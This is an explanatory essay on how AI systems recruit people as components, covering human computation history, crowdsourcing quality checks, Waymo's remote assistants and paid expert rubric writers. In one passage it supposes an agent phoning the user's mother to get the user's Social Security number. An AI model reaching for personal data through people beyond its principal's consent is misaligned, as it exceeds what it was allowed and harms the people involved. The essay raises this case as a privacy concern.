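# People as components of AI systems: how systems recruit humans for functions they cannot perform

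## What it means for a person to be a component of a system

A component fills a defined slot in a larger system. It takes a set input and returns a set output, and another part of the same kind could replace it. Engineers usually have a valve or a circuit in mind, but a person can also be a component. Examples include someone who labels photographs so that software can learn to recognise road signs, and a clerk who approves refunds that a program has already worked out. These people have agreed to do the work, and the system has recruited them through pay, play, employment, habit or attachment. Often they had no say in the system's purpose, and some don't know what it is.

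The larger system may be a firm with procedures and job descriptions, an online platform, or an ordinary computer program that stops and waits for a human answer. It may also be an AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, stress that a capable model becomes an agent only when surrounding software gives it actions it can take, gives it permission to take them, and lets it see the results, so that each one shapes the next step.

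Suppose an AI agent is planning the afternoon's deliveries for a courier company. One parcel is going to a shop that lists no opening hours and doesn't answer the phone. The agent cannot go to the shop to check whether it is open, so it offers $10 on a task marketplace for a photograph of the shopfront within twenty minutes. A passer-by accepts, takes the picture and walks on. The agent finds an "open" sign in the photograph and adds the shop to the route.

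The example is fictional but close to existing practice. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes RentAHuman, a start-up that lets AI agents book people to photograph a school building and document its condition, or to visit a new restaurant and report on the food.

In this example, the courier company is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The agent is the requester, the person or program that posts a task for people to do. The request probably travels through an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request a service from another. An API call names an operation and supplies the details, and the answer comes back in a form that the calling program can process. Bhatt calls the same arrangement a "Human API" when a person answers. For the agent's software, requesting a photograph can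 be much like requesting a weather forecast, except that the photograph takes longer and the photographer can refuse.

### A test with three conditions

A person is working as a component when all of these hold:

1. The system sends the person input in a set form.
2. The system can use what comes back without the person knowing what it is for.
3. Another person could fill the slot.

The passer-by meets all three conditions. She received an address, an instruction, a deadline and a price. She may guess that the picture is for a delivery, or that somebody is spying on a rival shop, but it is just as useful whatever she believes. Anyone with a phone within walking distance would have done as well. She would still meet the conditions if someone explained the whole plan to her, because the system does not need her to understand it.

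A family doctor who has seen the same patient for fifteen years does not receive problems in a set form. The patient comes in with tiredness, or with a cough that turns out to be an excuse to talk about something else, and the doctor has to work out what the question is. The doctor also has to know the purpose of the job, because the purpose determines what to ask next. But the doctor is partly replaceable. A stand-in can run the surgery for a week and treat the patients, but won't know that this particular patient never complains, and that knowledge was part of what the doctor supplied. Replaceability therefore comes in degrees, and some cases will be borderline.

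Bhatt contrasts a clinician who signs off on a treatment plan, and so exercises authority, with one whom an agent merely prompts to check for a fever, and who is then "functioning as a thermometer". The fever check easily passes the test for being a component. Whether a person is a component depends on the role they are filling at the time, so the same doctor can be a component for one task and not for another on the same day.

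Without all of the conditions, the definition would include people who are not components. An exam candidate gets questions in a set form, but the examiner wants that particular candidate's answers. Replaceability alone is not enough either, as a scale for rating people's involvement in technology projects unintentionally illustrates. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) proposes the scale, and its lowest grade for inclusion is "replaceable", meaning that the developers see any other human as a fair substitute. Workers who label data in small batches get that grade, and so do end users of the finished product. The grade seems right for end users, since one customer is much like another to a courier company, but nobody would call the customer a component of the company's route-planning software.

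*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent runs the job and calls people as tools, using a profile of each person's abilities, knowledge and authority to make decisions. The agent breaks the job into subtasks and calls the person when it lacks one of these. In the study, 16 people planned trips this way and another 16 wrote story outlines. The calls had a defined structure, as the test requires. But the agent is designed to begin by explaining the goal, and in the travel task it asked participants to state preferences and settle trade-offs such as cost against comfort, which only the traveller can do on a real trip. By the three conditions, then, a traveller using this system is mostly a customer whom the software consults, even though the software is designed to treat people as parts.

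### Four roles that one person can hold

Component is one of four roles that are easy to run together.

| Role | What puts someone in it | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Filling a slot that meets the three conditions | The passer-by |
| User | Making use of what the system produces | The driver who follows the route |
| Principal | Having the agent act on one's behalf and follow one's instructions | The courier company |
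| Overseer | Being able to understand, question, correct or stop what the system does | A dispatcher who can inspect the plan and halt it |

The definition of a principal follows *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The constitution reserves the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and for whom it should act. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests count but who cannot give the model orders.

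In this example the roles fall to different people, but one person can hold them all. Suppose the courier company is one woman with one van. She gives the agent its goal, drives the route it plans, and can switch it off. If she is parked near the shop, the agent may well ask her to take the photograph, and for those two minutes she holds all four roles. She is still doing a component's job when she takes the photograph, even though she can switch the agent off, and taking it gives her no more control over the agent.

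Bhatt imagines a case at the other extreme. Your agent wants to apply for a cheaper credit card and needs your Social Security number. You are in a meeting, so the agent calls your mother, who also has the number and usually answers her phone. She is only a component, because she didn't install the agent, gets no use from it and can't stop it. Some people hold none of the roles but still have something at stake, like the shopkeeper whose premises a stranger has just photographed. Zhu and Cai account for them by distinguishing the principal, the human operator who approves or takes over on the principal's behalf, and the affected people, who may be neither.

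"Human in the loop" loosely means a person whose input a system waits for at some step, but the phrase doesn't settle what role the person plays or whether they are effective in it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a survey by three law professors of how regulators use the idea, defines such a human as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. The definition deliberately leaves out any requirement that the person be effective, because the laws surveyed often put people into automated processes without making sure that they could do what the law required of them. The paper also lists nine roles that the person might be there to play, including correcting errors, slowing things down and carrying accountability.

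Who counts as being in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with an elevator example from the scholar Meg Jones. If the task is moving the car up and down, no human is in the loop, since elevator operators are gone. If the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in it. In the shop example, the passer-by is in the loop if the task is finding out whether the shop is open, and the dispatcher is in it if the task is approving the route. "There is a human in the loop" is true in both cases, but it doesn't specify whether that human is a part, a customer, a boss or a check on the machine. Even a dispatcher with a stop button may have little real control, for reasons that, according to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), are often outside the human's power.

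### Gun sights, amplifiers and Norbert Wiener

The confusion goes back to the phrase's origins. Anderson and Fort searched old publications and found the first exact use in print in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they suspect that engineers were already using something like it in the mid-1940s. The loop was a control loop, in which a machine measures the gap between where a weapon points and where it should point, makes a correction, and measures again. When a person works the controls, the signal passes through that person much as it passes through the motors and the wiring.

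Engineers designing control systems wanted to know what sort of component a person makes. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, Birmingham and Taylor (1954) argued from experiments that the simpler the operator's task, the more precise and less variable the responses, at least over short periods. They concluded that designers should arrange the machinery so that the human "need act only as a simple amplifier", a device that outputs a larger copy of its input signal.

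Birmingham and Taylor wanted this because a less adaptable person would be a more predictable component. As Anderson and Fort recount, Birmingham and Taylor knew that people adapt and that a good operator can get decent results from a badly designed system. They called this a great boon to the designer, but it also meant that an equation describing a person's behaviour at one machine would fail at the next. They preferred a mechanical device wherever one could do the job. If safety required a person to watch the machine anyway, that person might as well take over a component's work too, provided they did it more efficiently. Birmingham and Taylor treated the watching as a separate matter, and on Anderson and Fort's reading, they used "human in the loop" to mean the person acting as a component, not the person watching.

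In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission defined the same phrase as the capability for a human to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. Over some sixty years, the name for a part that engineers hoped to simplify and eventually remove had become the name of a safeguard. Anderson and Fort conclude that the phrase and related terms are unfit for ethical work, and propose replacing them with their rating scale. The scale may be more than the problem needs, because giving the part and the overseer different names would remove much of the confusion.

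Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication, came out of the same wartime research, having worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) turned from the machines to the organisations around them. Near the end of the 1954 edition, Wiener warned that when an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings, it matters little that they are flesh and blood, since whatever serves as an element in a machine is an element in it. His examples were bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations, none of which needs a computer.

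This is a moral complaint with no measurements behind it, and workers in real organisations do much that no job description mentions. But the complaint has a specific target. According to Steve Heims's introduction to the 1989 reprint, the first edition criticised organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, and Wiener offered the book as a protest against this "inhuman use of human beings". Communication in the shop example is also one-way. The passer-by may see the owner carrying the last of the stock out to a truck and realise that the shop is closing for good, but if the task form accepts only one photograph, the agent just gets a lit window and an "open" sign.

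Wiener also discussed Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which machines that cannot act for themselves conquer mankind by using men as their "subordinate organs". He took this as a figure of speech, because the machines of his day were too crude to pursue purposes of their own. The danger he saw was that some people would use machines to control the rest. That danger remains, although machines are now less crude.

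### When software picks the task and the person

In a firm, a manager decides what needs doing and whom to ask. On a crowdsourcing platform, which offers small online tasks to a large pool of workers, software hands out the work, but a human requester has traditionally decided what the task is. Similarly, according to Tang and colleagues, earlier research systems that called on people as if they were a service typically ran on a fixed task structure or took direction from an outside controller.

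An AI agent can take over those choices. In the shop example, the agent found that it lacked a fact, decided to use a person to get it, wrote the request, picked someone to do it and judged the result. Nobody at the courier company decided to hire a photographer. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, exists so that agents can hire people in this way. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes the platform's API, a second connection that uses a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools, and an escrow system for payments. A human can also dictate the whole request and use the agent only to write it down, and the passer-by may have no way to tell whether the human or the agent made the choices.

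Software can also be a principal, giving instructions as well as taking them. Under Anthropic's rules, a participant's role in a conversation depends on their position in it, not on what kind of entity they are. A Claude model that directs other Claude models is in effect their operator or user, and they should treat its instructions accordingly. So the program that hires the passer-by might be taking instructions from another program, with the courier company several steps further up and unaware that she exists.

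Under those rules she is fairly clearly not a principal, so if she writes back "don't send the van, the street is flooded", the agent should treat that as information and not as an order. Otherwise it would have to obey anyone who picked up a $10 job. Anthropic does want its models to be honest and considerate towards people in her position, and to care about their wellbeing. But she cannot stop the van herself, and she can report the flood only if the form has room for it.

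## How software hands a task to a person and checks the answer

When a program needs a person, it usually identifies what it is missing, defines a task that would supply it, writes instructions, and posts the task or calls somebody directly. It then receives a result, checks it, pays, and resumes the job it had paused. The courier company's agent followed all of these steps to get one $10 photograph. Researchers and Amazon worked out the steps in the 2000s, long before AI agents, when computers could not reliably read faded newsprint or tell what was in a picture.

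Most of the methods come from four systems. Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, helped create two of them, the ESP Game and reCAPTCHA. In the ESP Game, pairs of strangers labelled images online. reCAPTCHA transcribed old books and newspapers using the distorted words that people type to prove to a website that they are human. Amazon Mechanical Turk opened in late 2005 as a marketplace for tasks that often paid a few cents each. MIT Technology Review's *Pennies for Web Jobs* explained that the name comes from a fake eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a chess master hidden inside. Soylent, a research prototype from 2010, added buttons to Microsoft Word that sent paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading.

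Human computation is the use of many people's judgements as steps in a computer program, for problems that computers cannot yet solve. *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (Prakash and Mathewson, 2020) traces the term's current use in computer science to von Ahn's 2005 dissertation.

### Finding the gap and cutting out a task

reCAPTCHA had a neat way of finding gaps. Two different programs for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text, read each scanned page. Software compared the two readings with each other and with a dictionary, and sent people only the words on which the programs disagreed or which the dictionary lacked. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA*, reported in 2008 that at least one program had misread about 96% of the flagged words, while both had correctly read 99.74% of the rest. Neither program had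 to estimate its own reliability.

The next step is to separate out a task that a stranger can do. Amazon applied in 2001 for a patent, *Hybrid machine/human computing arrangement*, and received it in 2007. In the patent, a program or its operator breaks a job into basic operations "that any human can trivially perform without any special training or education", such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

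Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) found in *Soylent* that roughly 30% of the work returned on open-ended tasks, such as "improve this paragraph", was poor. They described two extreme types of worker. The "Lazy Turker" does the least that will earn the fee. One was given an error-filled school essay on *Of Mice and Men* to proofread and inserted a single character. The "Eager Beaver" does too much. For example, a worker asked to reword one phrase supplied ten adjectives in a row, which made the sentence ungrammatical.

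Their remedy was to cut the job into three stages, which they called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, Soylent worked like this:

1. **Find.** Ten workers mark passages that could be shorter. The software keeps any passage that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix.** Five workers rewrite each passage. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only that part of it.
3. **Verify.** Five other workers flag rewrites that contain bad grammar or change the meaning, and a majority vote removes them. Nobody who worked on Fix may vote.

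Separating Find from Fix matters because a lazy worker who does both will pick the easiest mistake and stop. When the stages are separate, the software chooses the passage and the lazy worker has to deal with it. But dividing a job also hides parts of it from the workers. In one technical sentence, two workers shortened two parallel phrases, one by deleting the words in brackets and the other by deleting the words before the brackets. Each cut was reasonable, but neither worker could know about the other's, and the phrases no longer matched.

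### When a person is worth the fee

Under the rule from decision theory, software that detects a gap should pay a person to fill it only when doing so would reduce the expected loss by more than the fee.

Suppose the courier's agent is 70% sure that the shop is open, and a mistake costs $100 whether the van drives to a closed shop or skips an open one. If the agent acts on its own guess, its expected loss is 30% of $100, or $30. A photograph that gives the right answer 95% of the time cuts the expected loss to $5, so it is worth paying up to $25 for one. If the fee is $10, the company saves $15 on average.

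In symbols, let *p* be the chance that the agent's own guess is right, *q* the chance that the person's answer is right, *L* the loss from a mistake and *c* the fee. When *q* is at least as large as *p*, the agent should call if

(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

An agent that is already 95% sure the shop is open should not ask a person for a photograph. If the photograph shows the shop closed, the agent has two equally reliable sources that disagree, so the odds are even. If it shows the shop open, the agent does what it would have done anyway. A single photograph therefore never improves the decision, and even a one-cent fee is wasted. Two photographs from different people could together outweigh the agent's guess if their errors were independent, but the pair would save only about $4.30.

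The fee, *c*, should also include the cost of waiting, such as when the van stands idle for twenty minutes while the passer-by walks over.

The weak point is *p*, because the agent has to estimate accurately how often it is right. An agent that is 95% sure but right only 70% of the time will turn down a photograph worth $25. reCAPTCHA avoided this problem by comparing two programs, which is a good option whenever a second program that makes different mistakes is available. Prakash and Mathewson point to work by Ece Kamar, a researcher at Microsoft, on how an AI system can reason about when and how to query people. Kamar's *Hybrid Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2016) describes people available on demand as both "components and verifiers of AI systems", so the software may ask a person for an answer or for a check on an answer it already has.

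### Posting, waiting and paying

In Amazon's patent, the requesting program uses an API to specify the kind of task, the input, the required accuracy, the security level, the time limit and the cost. A central server looks for registered people who fit. A job might require French speakers with a past accuracy of at least 90%, and at least ten people on each subtask. The server can email tasks to people or queue them on a website for people to collect. It also computes a "power rating" for the available crowd, which the patent compares to a processor's clock speed.

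Amazon sold access to human workers through Mechanical Turk, which it advertised as "Human intelligence through an API". Rough Type, a technology blog, explained when the patent was granted that a programmer could write a human step directly into a program. When the program reached that step, it posted the task to the website, someone did it for a small payment, and the answer went back to the computer running the program.

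People slow a system down mostly because it has to wait for them to accept a task. When Bernstein and colleagues tested Soylent's shortening tool, the median wait for workers to accept the tasks was 18.5 minutes across the three stages, while the median time spent working was just under two minutes. To keep one missing answer from holding up the process, the software moved on after a time limit if it had a minimum number of answers, usually six for Find and three for each later stage. The writer could keep typing in the meantime. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average, including 38 cents for the final vote.

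These systems rewarded people in different ways. ESP players got points, and reCAPTCHA users got into the website they were trying to reach. Mechanical Turk workers earned money, and the requester could approve or reject each piece of work. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), anything the requester had not reviewed after 30 days was approved automatically. The patent also allowed pay to depend on the quality of a person's work.

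### Checking an answer that the software doesn't know

When a program asks a person for an answer it lacks, it cannot check the reply against a known answer. Each of the early systems worked around this in its own way.

The ESP Game checked answers by agreement between strangers. It paired players at random, showed both the same image and gave them no way to communicate. They scored when both had typed the same word. The rules told them only to "think like each other", not to describe the picture, but the easiest way to match a stranger is to type something you can both see. The matching word became a label for the image and a "taboo word" that later pairs could not use for it. Once "man" and "picture" were taboo, players had to find something more specific.

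In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, von Ahn and Dabbish reported that 13,630 people had produced 1.27 million labels for almost 294,000 images in four months of 2003. They asked 15 people who had not played to judge the first six labels on each of 20 images. On average, the judges said they would use 85% of the labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and that 1.7% had nothing to do with the image. The test was small, but the result is impressive because players were never asked to describe the images.

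reCAPTCHA put a known word beside an unknown one. The user saw two distorted words in random order and couldn't tell which was which. Someone who typed the known word correctly was probably human and probably careful, so the software recorded their reading of the other word as a plausible guess. Each person's guess counted as one vote and each OCR program's as half a vote, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to win. Two people and one program could settle a word, or three people against both programs. In the second case the word joined the stock of known words, so each hard-won answer helped to check later ones.

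Von Ahn and colleagues tested reCAPTCHA on 50 articles from old issues of *The New York Times*, totaling 24,080 words. After some automatic clean-up, it got 99.1% of the words right, against 83.5% for a standard OCR program. It made 216 errors, compared with 189 originally in the professional transcriptions that served as the answer key. Within a year of launch, the system had transcribed more than 440 million words.

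In Soylent, people judged other people's work, with weaker results. Of 126 suggested cuts in the shortening test, 37 were ungrammatical. Voters in the Verify step removed 19 of those, along with 15 grammatical ones. This reduced the ungrammatical share from 29% to about 20%, or 18 of the 92 remaining suggestions. Bernstein and colleagues counted the 15 as mistakes, although the voters were also checking for changes of meaning and may have had good reasons for removing some of them. Soylent's proofreading tool did better, catching 33 of 49 errors in five test texts and fixing 29 of those, while Word's own checker caught 15.

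### Majority voting and shared mistakes

Voting works because independent people rarely make the same mistake together. Suppose each worker answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. With three workers, the chance that all are right is 51.2%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Applied to the $100 mistake in the shop example, the figures look like this:

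| Workers | Majority is right | Expected loss | Saving per added worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | $20.00 | |
| 3 | 89.6% | $10.40 | $4.80 |
| 5 | 94.2% | $5.79 | $2.30 |

The last column applies the calling rule again. Five voters are well worth hiring at a few cents per answer, but at $10 per photograph even the second and third aren't. Voting also reduces accuracy when most people get the question wrong. If each worker is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

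Checking answers by comparing several people's responses depends on those people making mistakes independently. Five passers-by photographing the courier's shop would all send back pictures of the same lit window and "open" sign, even if the owner had closed for good that morning. Soylent's workers had a similar problem with a text that used "GUI" (graphical user interface) where the author meant "GUIs". They didn't know the term, so adding more workers would not have helped.

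People can also give wrong answers deliberately. Von Ahn and Dabbish worried that players of the ESP Game might agree online to type "a" for every image, so that every pair would match instantly on a worthless label. If the time pairs took to agree dropped suddenly, they planned to have the game match players with recordings of earlier, honest players, whose answers would not match the "a". Another defence was to ban a pair from using the same word twice in a session.

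AI models create the same problem even when workers don't conspire. If five workers all copy their answer from one model that is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time. The requester pays five fees for one model's answer, and the unanimous vote looks like strong evidence. Once three of the five copy the model, their answer always wins and the other two votes have no effect. If only two copy it, the panel is right 89.6% of the time, the same as three independent workers.

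Some crowd workers were already using language models to answer tasks in 2023. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used a classifier to estimate how many responses to a Mechanical Turk writing task came from language models, and concluded that machines produced much of the text that requesters believed they were buying from people. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) gives the estimate as up to 46% of workers. At that rate, a random panel of five would include at least three AI users about 43% of the time. They might use different models or correct the output, so this figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

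reCAPTCHA's known word is no defence here, since a model that can read one word can probably read both. A better defence is to combine checkers that fail in different ways. Soylent's workers and Word's grammar checker tended to catch different errors in the proofreading test, and together they flagged 82% of them, against 67% for the workers alone.

### What became of these systems

Google bought a licence for the ESP Game in 2006 and ran its own version until September 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013). reCAPTCHA had digitised thirty years of *The New York Times* by 2012, also according to EduTechWiki. Mechanical Turk lasted the longest. Amazon stopped taking new customers in July 2026 and closed it permanently on September 30. The closure also removed its workers from two other Amazon services that had used them for labelling and review. More than 500,000 people had once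 signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* by Kauffman (2026), a former worker, but users of the finished products rarely saw them.

Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk, as TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) noted, but AI had by then taken over some of the simple data tasks that filled the site. Current models can label a photograph or transcribe an old newspaper without help. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers on many language tasks. It also cites a course assignment that rebuilt older crowdsourcing pipelines with models instead of people, and the results varied a lot with the complexity of the task.

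The cycle is still useful where software no longer relies on crowds. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (2023) pointed out that language models fit easily into Find-Fix-Verify, where each stage has a set input and output. More than twenty years earlier, Amazon's patent had allowed some of the "nodes" that answer requests to be computers, with the requesting program collecting their answers in the same way. Voting is harder to carry over because repeated calls to one model don't produce independent votes.

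Prakash and Mathewson describe Calendar.help, a scheduling service from 2017 whose users copied a virtual assistant into an email to have it arrange a meeting. Trained staff did all the work in the first version. The designers then moved some of the tasks to crowd workers and later automated a few of them, expecting to need fewer people as they collected more data.

### Tendem, a current hybrid

In newer services, an AI model often does most of the job and calls in a person when it gets stuck. RentAHuman does this for errands, and Tendem does it for office work such as collecting business contacts, cleaning spreadsheets and writing market reports. The main public evidence on how well Tendem works is *Tendem* (2025), in which Toloka tests its own service.

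A client describes a job to Tendem in plain language. Tendem's AI agent reads any attached files, asks questions and breaks the job into steps, with "gates" where a human expert supervises the critical or risky ones. The software picks an expert with suitable skills. The agent then does most of the work and calls the expert when sources conflict, a check fails or a step carries too much risk. Automatic checks run throughout, for example on whether totals add up and citations match their sources. A final round of checks sends doubtful cases to a second human reviewer before the client gets the result. An expert who audits a plan has to know what the client wants, so the expert is less like a component than a person asked to photograph a shopfront.

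Toloka compared Tendem, freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent working alone on the same 94 tasks. Raters graded the results without knowing which of the three had produced them.

| | Tendem | Upwork | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "good" | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Rated "bad" | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Median time | 16.4 hours | 35 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Median price | $32 | $50 | subscription |
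| Average price | $69.20 | $48 | subscription |

Tendem is cheaper in one price row and more expensive in the other because a few difficult jobs needed a lot of expert time. A client who bought all 94 would have paid about $6,500 for Tendem and $4,500 on Upwork. Dividing the average price by the share of good results gives about $93 per good result for Tendem and $90 for Upwork, so on this evidence Tendem is faster and more reliable but not cheaper.

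The quality figures also call for caution. Only one rater graded each result, although Toloka spot-checked many of the grades. On Upwork, Toloka preferred the cheapest bidder with a job-success score above 80%, or a promising newcomer, so better freelancers might have narrowed the gap. The ChatGPT Agent results date from 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since then.

The comparison also omits Tendem's AI agent working without experts, so it doesn't show how much the people added. Toloka tested the agent alone only on public benchmarks, where it scored close to ChatGPT Agent, with 71.0% against 68.9% on a difficult web-browsing test. This suggests the experts and the extra checks account for much of the 34-point lead on the office tasks, but running the agent alone on the same 94 jobs would have been a far better test.

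## The functions people are still recruited to supply

Even with current AI models, systems still recruit people when they lack one of these:

1. senses at a particular place
2. a body that can act there
3. a verified identity or legal standing, such as a licence
4. judgement that other people will accept
5. someone to bear liability

One person can supply several of these functions in the same job. The passer-by in the shop example had to walk to the shop before she could look at it.

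AI systems can use people to observe things for them. In a recent case, Bhatt mentions that one user's agent reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that can work through its owner's messaging apps, calendar and files. The employees who answered told it about kitchens it couldn't look into, and they got nothing in return. Other requesters do pay for observations. Semafor, citing WIRED, mentions an advertisement on RentAHuman that offered $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington.

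### The people behind Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses people for several of the five functions. A US senator's inquiry in 2026 revealed unusual detail about some of them.

Some people are recruited only for a simple physical task. A Waymo car cannot drive off if a passenger leaves a door open, and the cars in service in early 2026 could not shut their own doors. In Atlanta, Waymo and the delivery platform DoorDash started a pilot that alerts couriers near the stranded car, according to 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*. Gioino (2026), in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*, described one offer of $6.25 for taking the job and $5 more for completing it. The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* explained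 that the courier had to send proof to get the $5. In Los Angeles, tow-truck drivers have reported getting up to $24 through an app called Honk, though finding the car can take up to an hour. These payments are high for closing a door, but Waymo earns nothing from the car until someone does it.

Waymo also keeps people on duty to respond to requests from its cars. In a letter of February 17, 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said it has about 70 of these assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to the pool. An assistant certified for that type of request replies, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. The requests range from checking whether a cab is clean or occupied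 to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

Waymo's remote assistants cannot steer or brake. The car's software keeps driving while it waits for their suggestions, and it can reject them. Waymo sums up this arrangement in the title of *Advice, not control* (2026). The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, and Waymo wrote that nobody had used it outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

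Waymo's figure of about 70 remote assistance agents doesn't show how often its cars need human help, though Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* takes it as proof that they handle the vast majority of situations without human input. The cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so each hour that an assistant is on duty covers about 340 miles. If an answer takes ten seconds, a busy assistant can give 360 an hour, so the staffing is compatible with anything from very rare answers to about one per mile. Waymo says that its cars resolve most of their questions before anyone replies, and that requests per mile are falling. It won't give the number, and neither will the other six companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

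The exact wording of one exchange is public because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating it. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

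The car was doing the right thing until a person told it to do something else. Markey's office uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice, which seems fair. It also wonders whether the assistant held a US driver's licence. The lack of a US licence was probably not the cause, since Waymo requires its assistants to be licensed drivers and those with only foreign licences work in the Philippines.

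Licences belong to the third function. Nuro, another self-driving company, wrote to Markey that all its remote assistants must have a US driver's licence and a clean driving record. It also wrote that California's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the assistants based in the state and adds them to the company's permits. A Nuro assistant gets a question about a confusing scene and returns a structured answer, much as at Waymo. A program might give the same answer, but it has no driver's licence and so could not meet these requirements.

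Waymo also relies on people to deal with the authorities. A senior team based in the US handles police, collisions and towing. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB. An agent that can call 80 restaurants could presumably call 911, but the police may still prefer to talk to a human.

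### Experts who write the marking scheme

AI companies buy judgement on a much larger scale. A model can learn to write software by trial and error because a program can automatically check whether the code runs and produces the right output. There is no comparable check for the quality of a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like, according to *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*.

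Katya, a pseudonym, lost her work in content marketing to ChatGPT and then took a job through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an article that features her, describes the job. Several hundred people on her project made up questions that a chatbot user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then wrote a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and reviewers then checked the results. Managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for.

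Her work took skill, but she still met the three conditions for being a component. Her checklist gives the developer something to grade a model's advertising copy against, roughly as a working program does for code.

Demand for this work has continued even though the models have improved a great deal. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4. The median rate for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. These advertised rates don't show how many hours of work anyone gets. Mercor says it pays its experts a total of $4 million a day.

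### Someone to answer for the result

OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent from 2025, could fill a shopping basket but handed control back to the user to pay at the checkout. Bhatt argues that the user also took over responsibility for items the agent had chosen. He describes the same pattern in hiring, where an agent ranks the candidates, a manager approves the top one, and the manager's side has to answer any discrimination claim.

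Bhatt argues that agents collect these confirmations "precisely to insulate their developers from consequences". He offers no evidence of intent, and the developers may have added the confirmations because most people want to check their basket before paying. They could well have both motives.

A person can also get the blame for a system's failure without having been hired to take it. Two days after the NTSB published its account of the Austin incident, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The headline blamed the human assistant, whose only contribution was the word "No", but the NTSB had not made that determination and was still investigating the probable cause.

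### Bhatt's case against being "on call"

Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge, published his argument in *Noema Magazine* in March 2026. It starts from what he calls the observation gap, which arises because agents work on digital information and get stuck when a job depends on something nobody has digitised. One human observation can then set off a long chain of actions. In his example, an agent identifies a possible neurological condition in a patient, books an MRI scan and asks her to go. Once the agent has the scan, it compares it with earlier images, orders blood tests and books a specialist without asking her anything else.

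Calling the Human API is almost always the safest option for the agent, because an answer reduces its uncertainty, while its calculation leaves out the person's time, attention and privacy. Bhatt fears that people will go from "in the loop" to "on call". He compares the agent to a driver who never lets go of the steering wheel and only asks somebody to look out of the window now and then.

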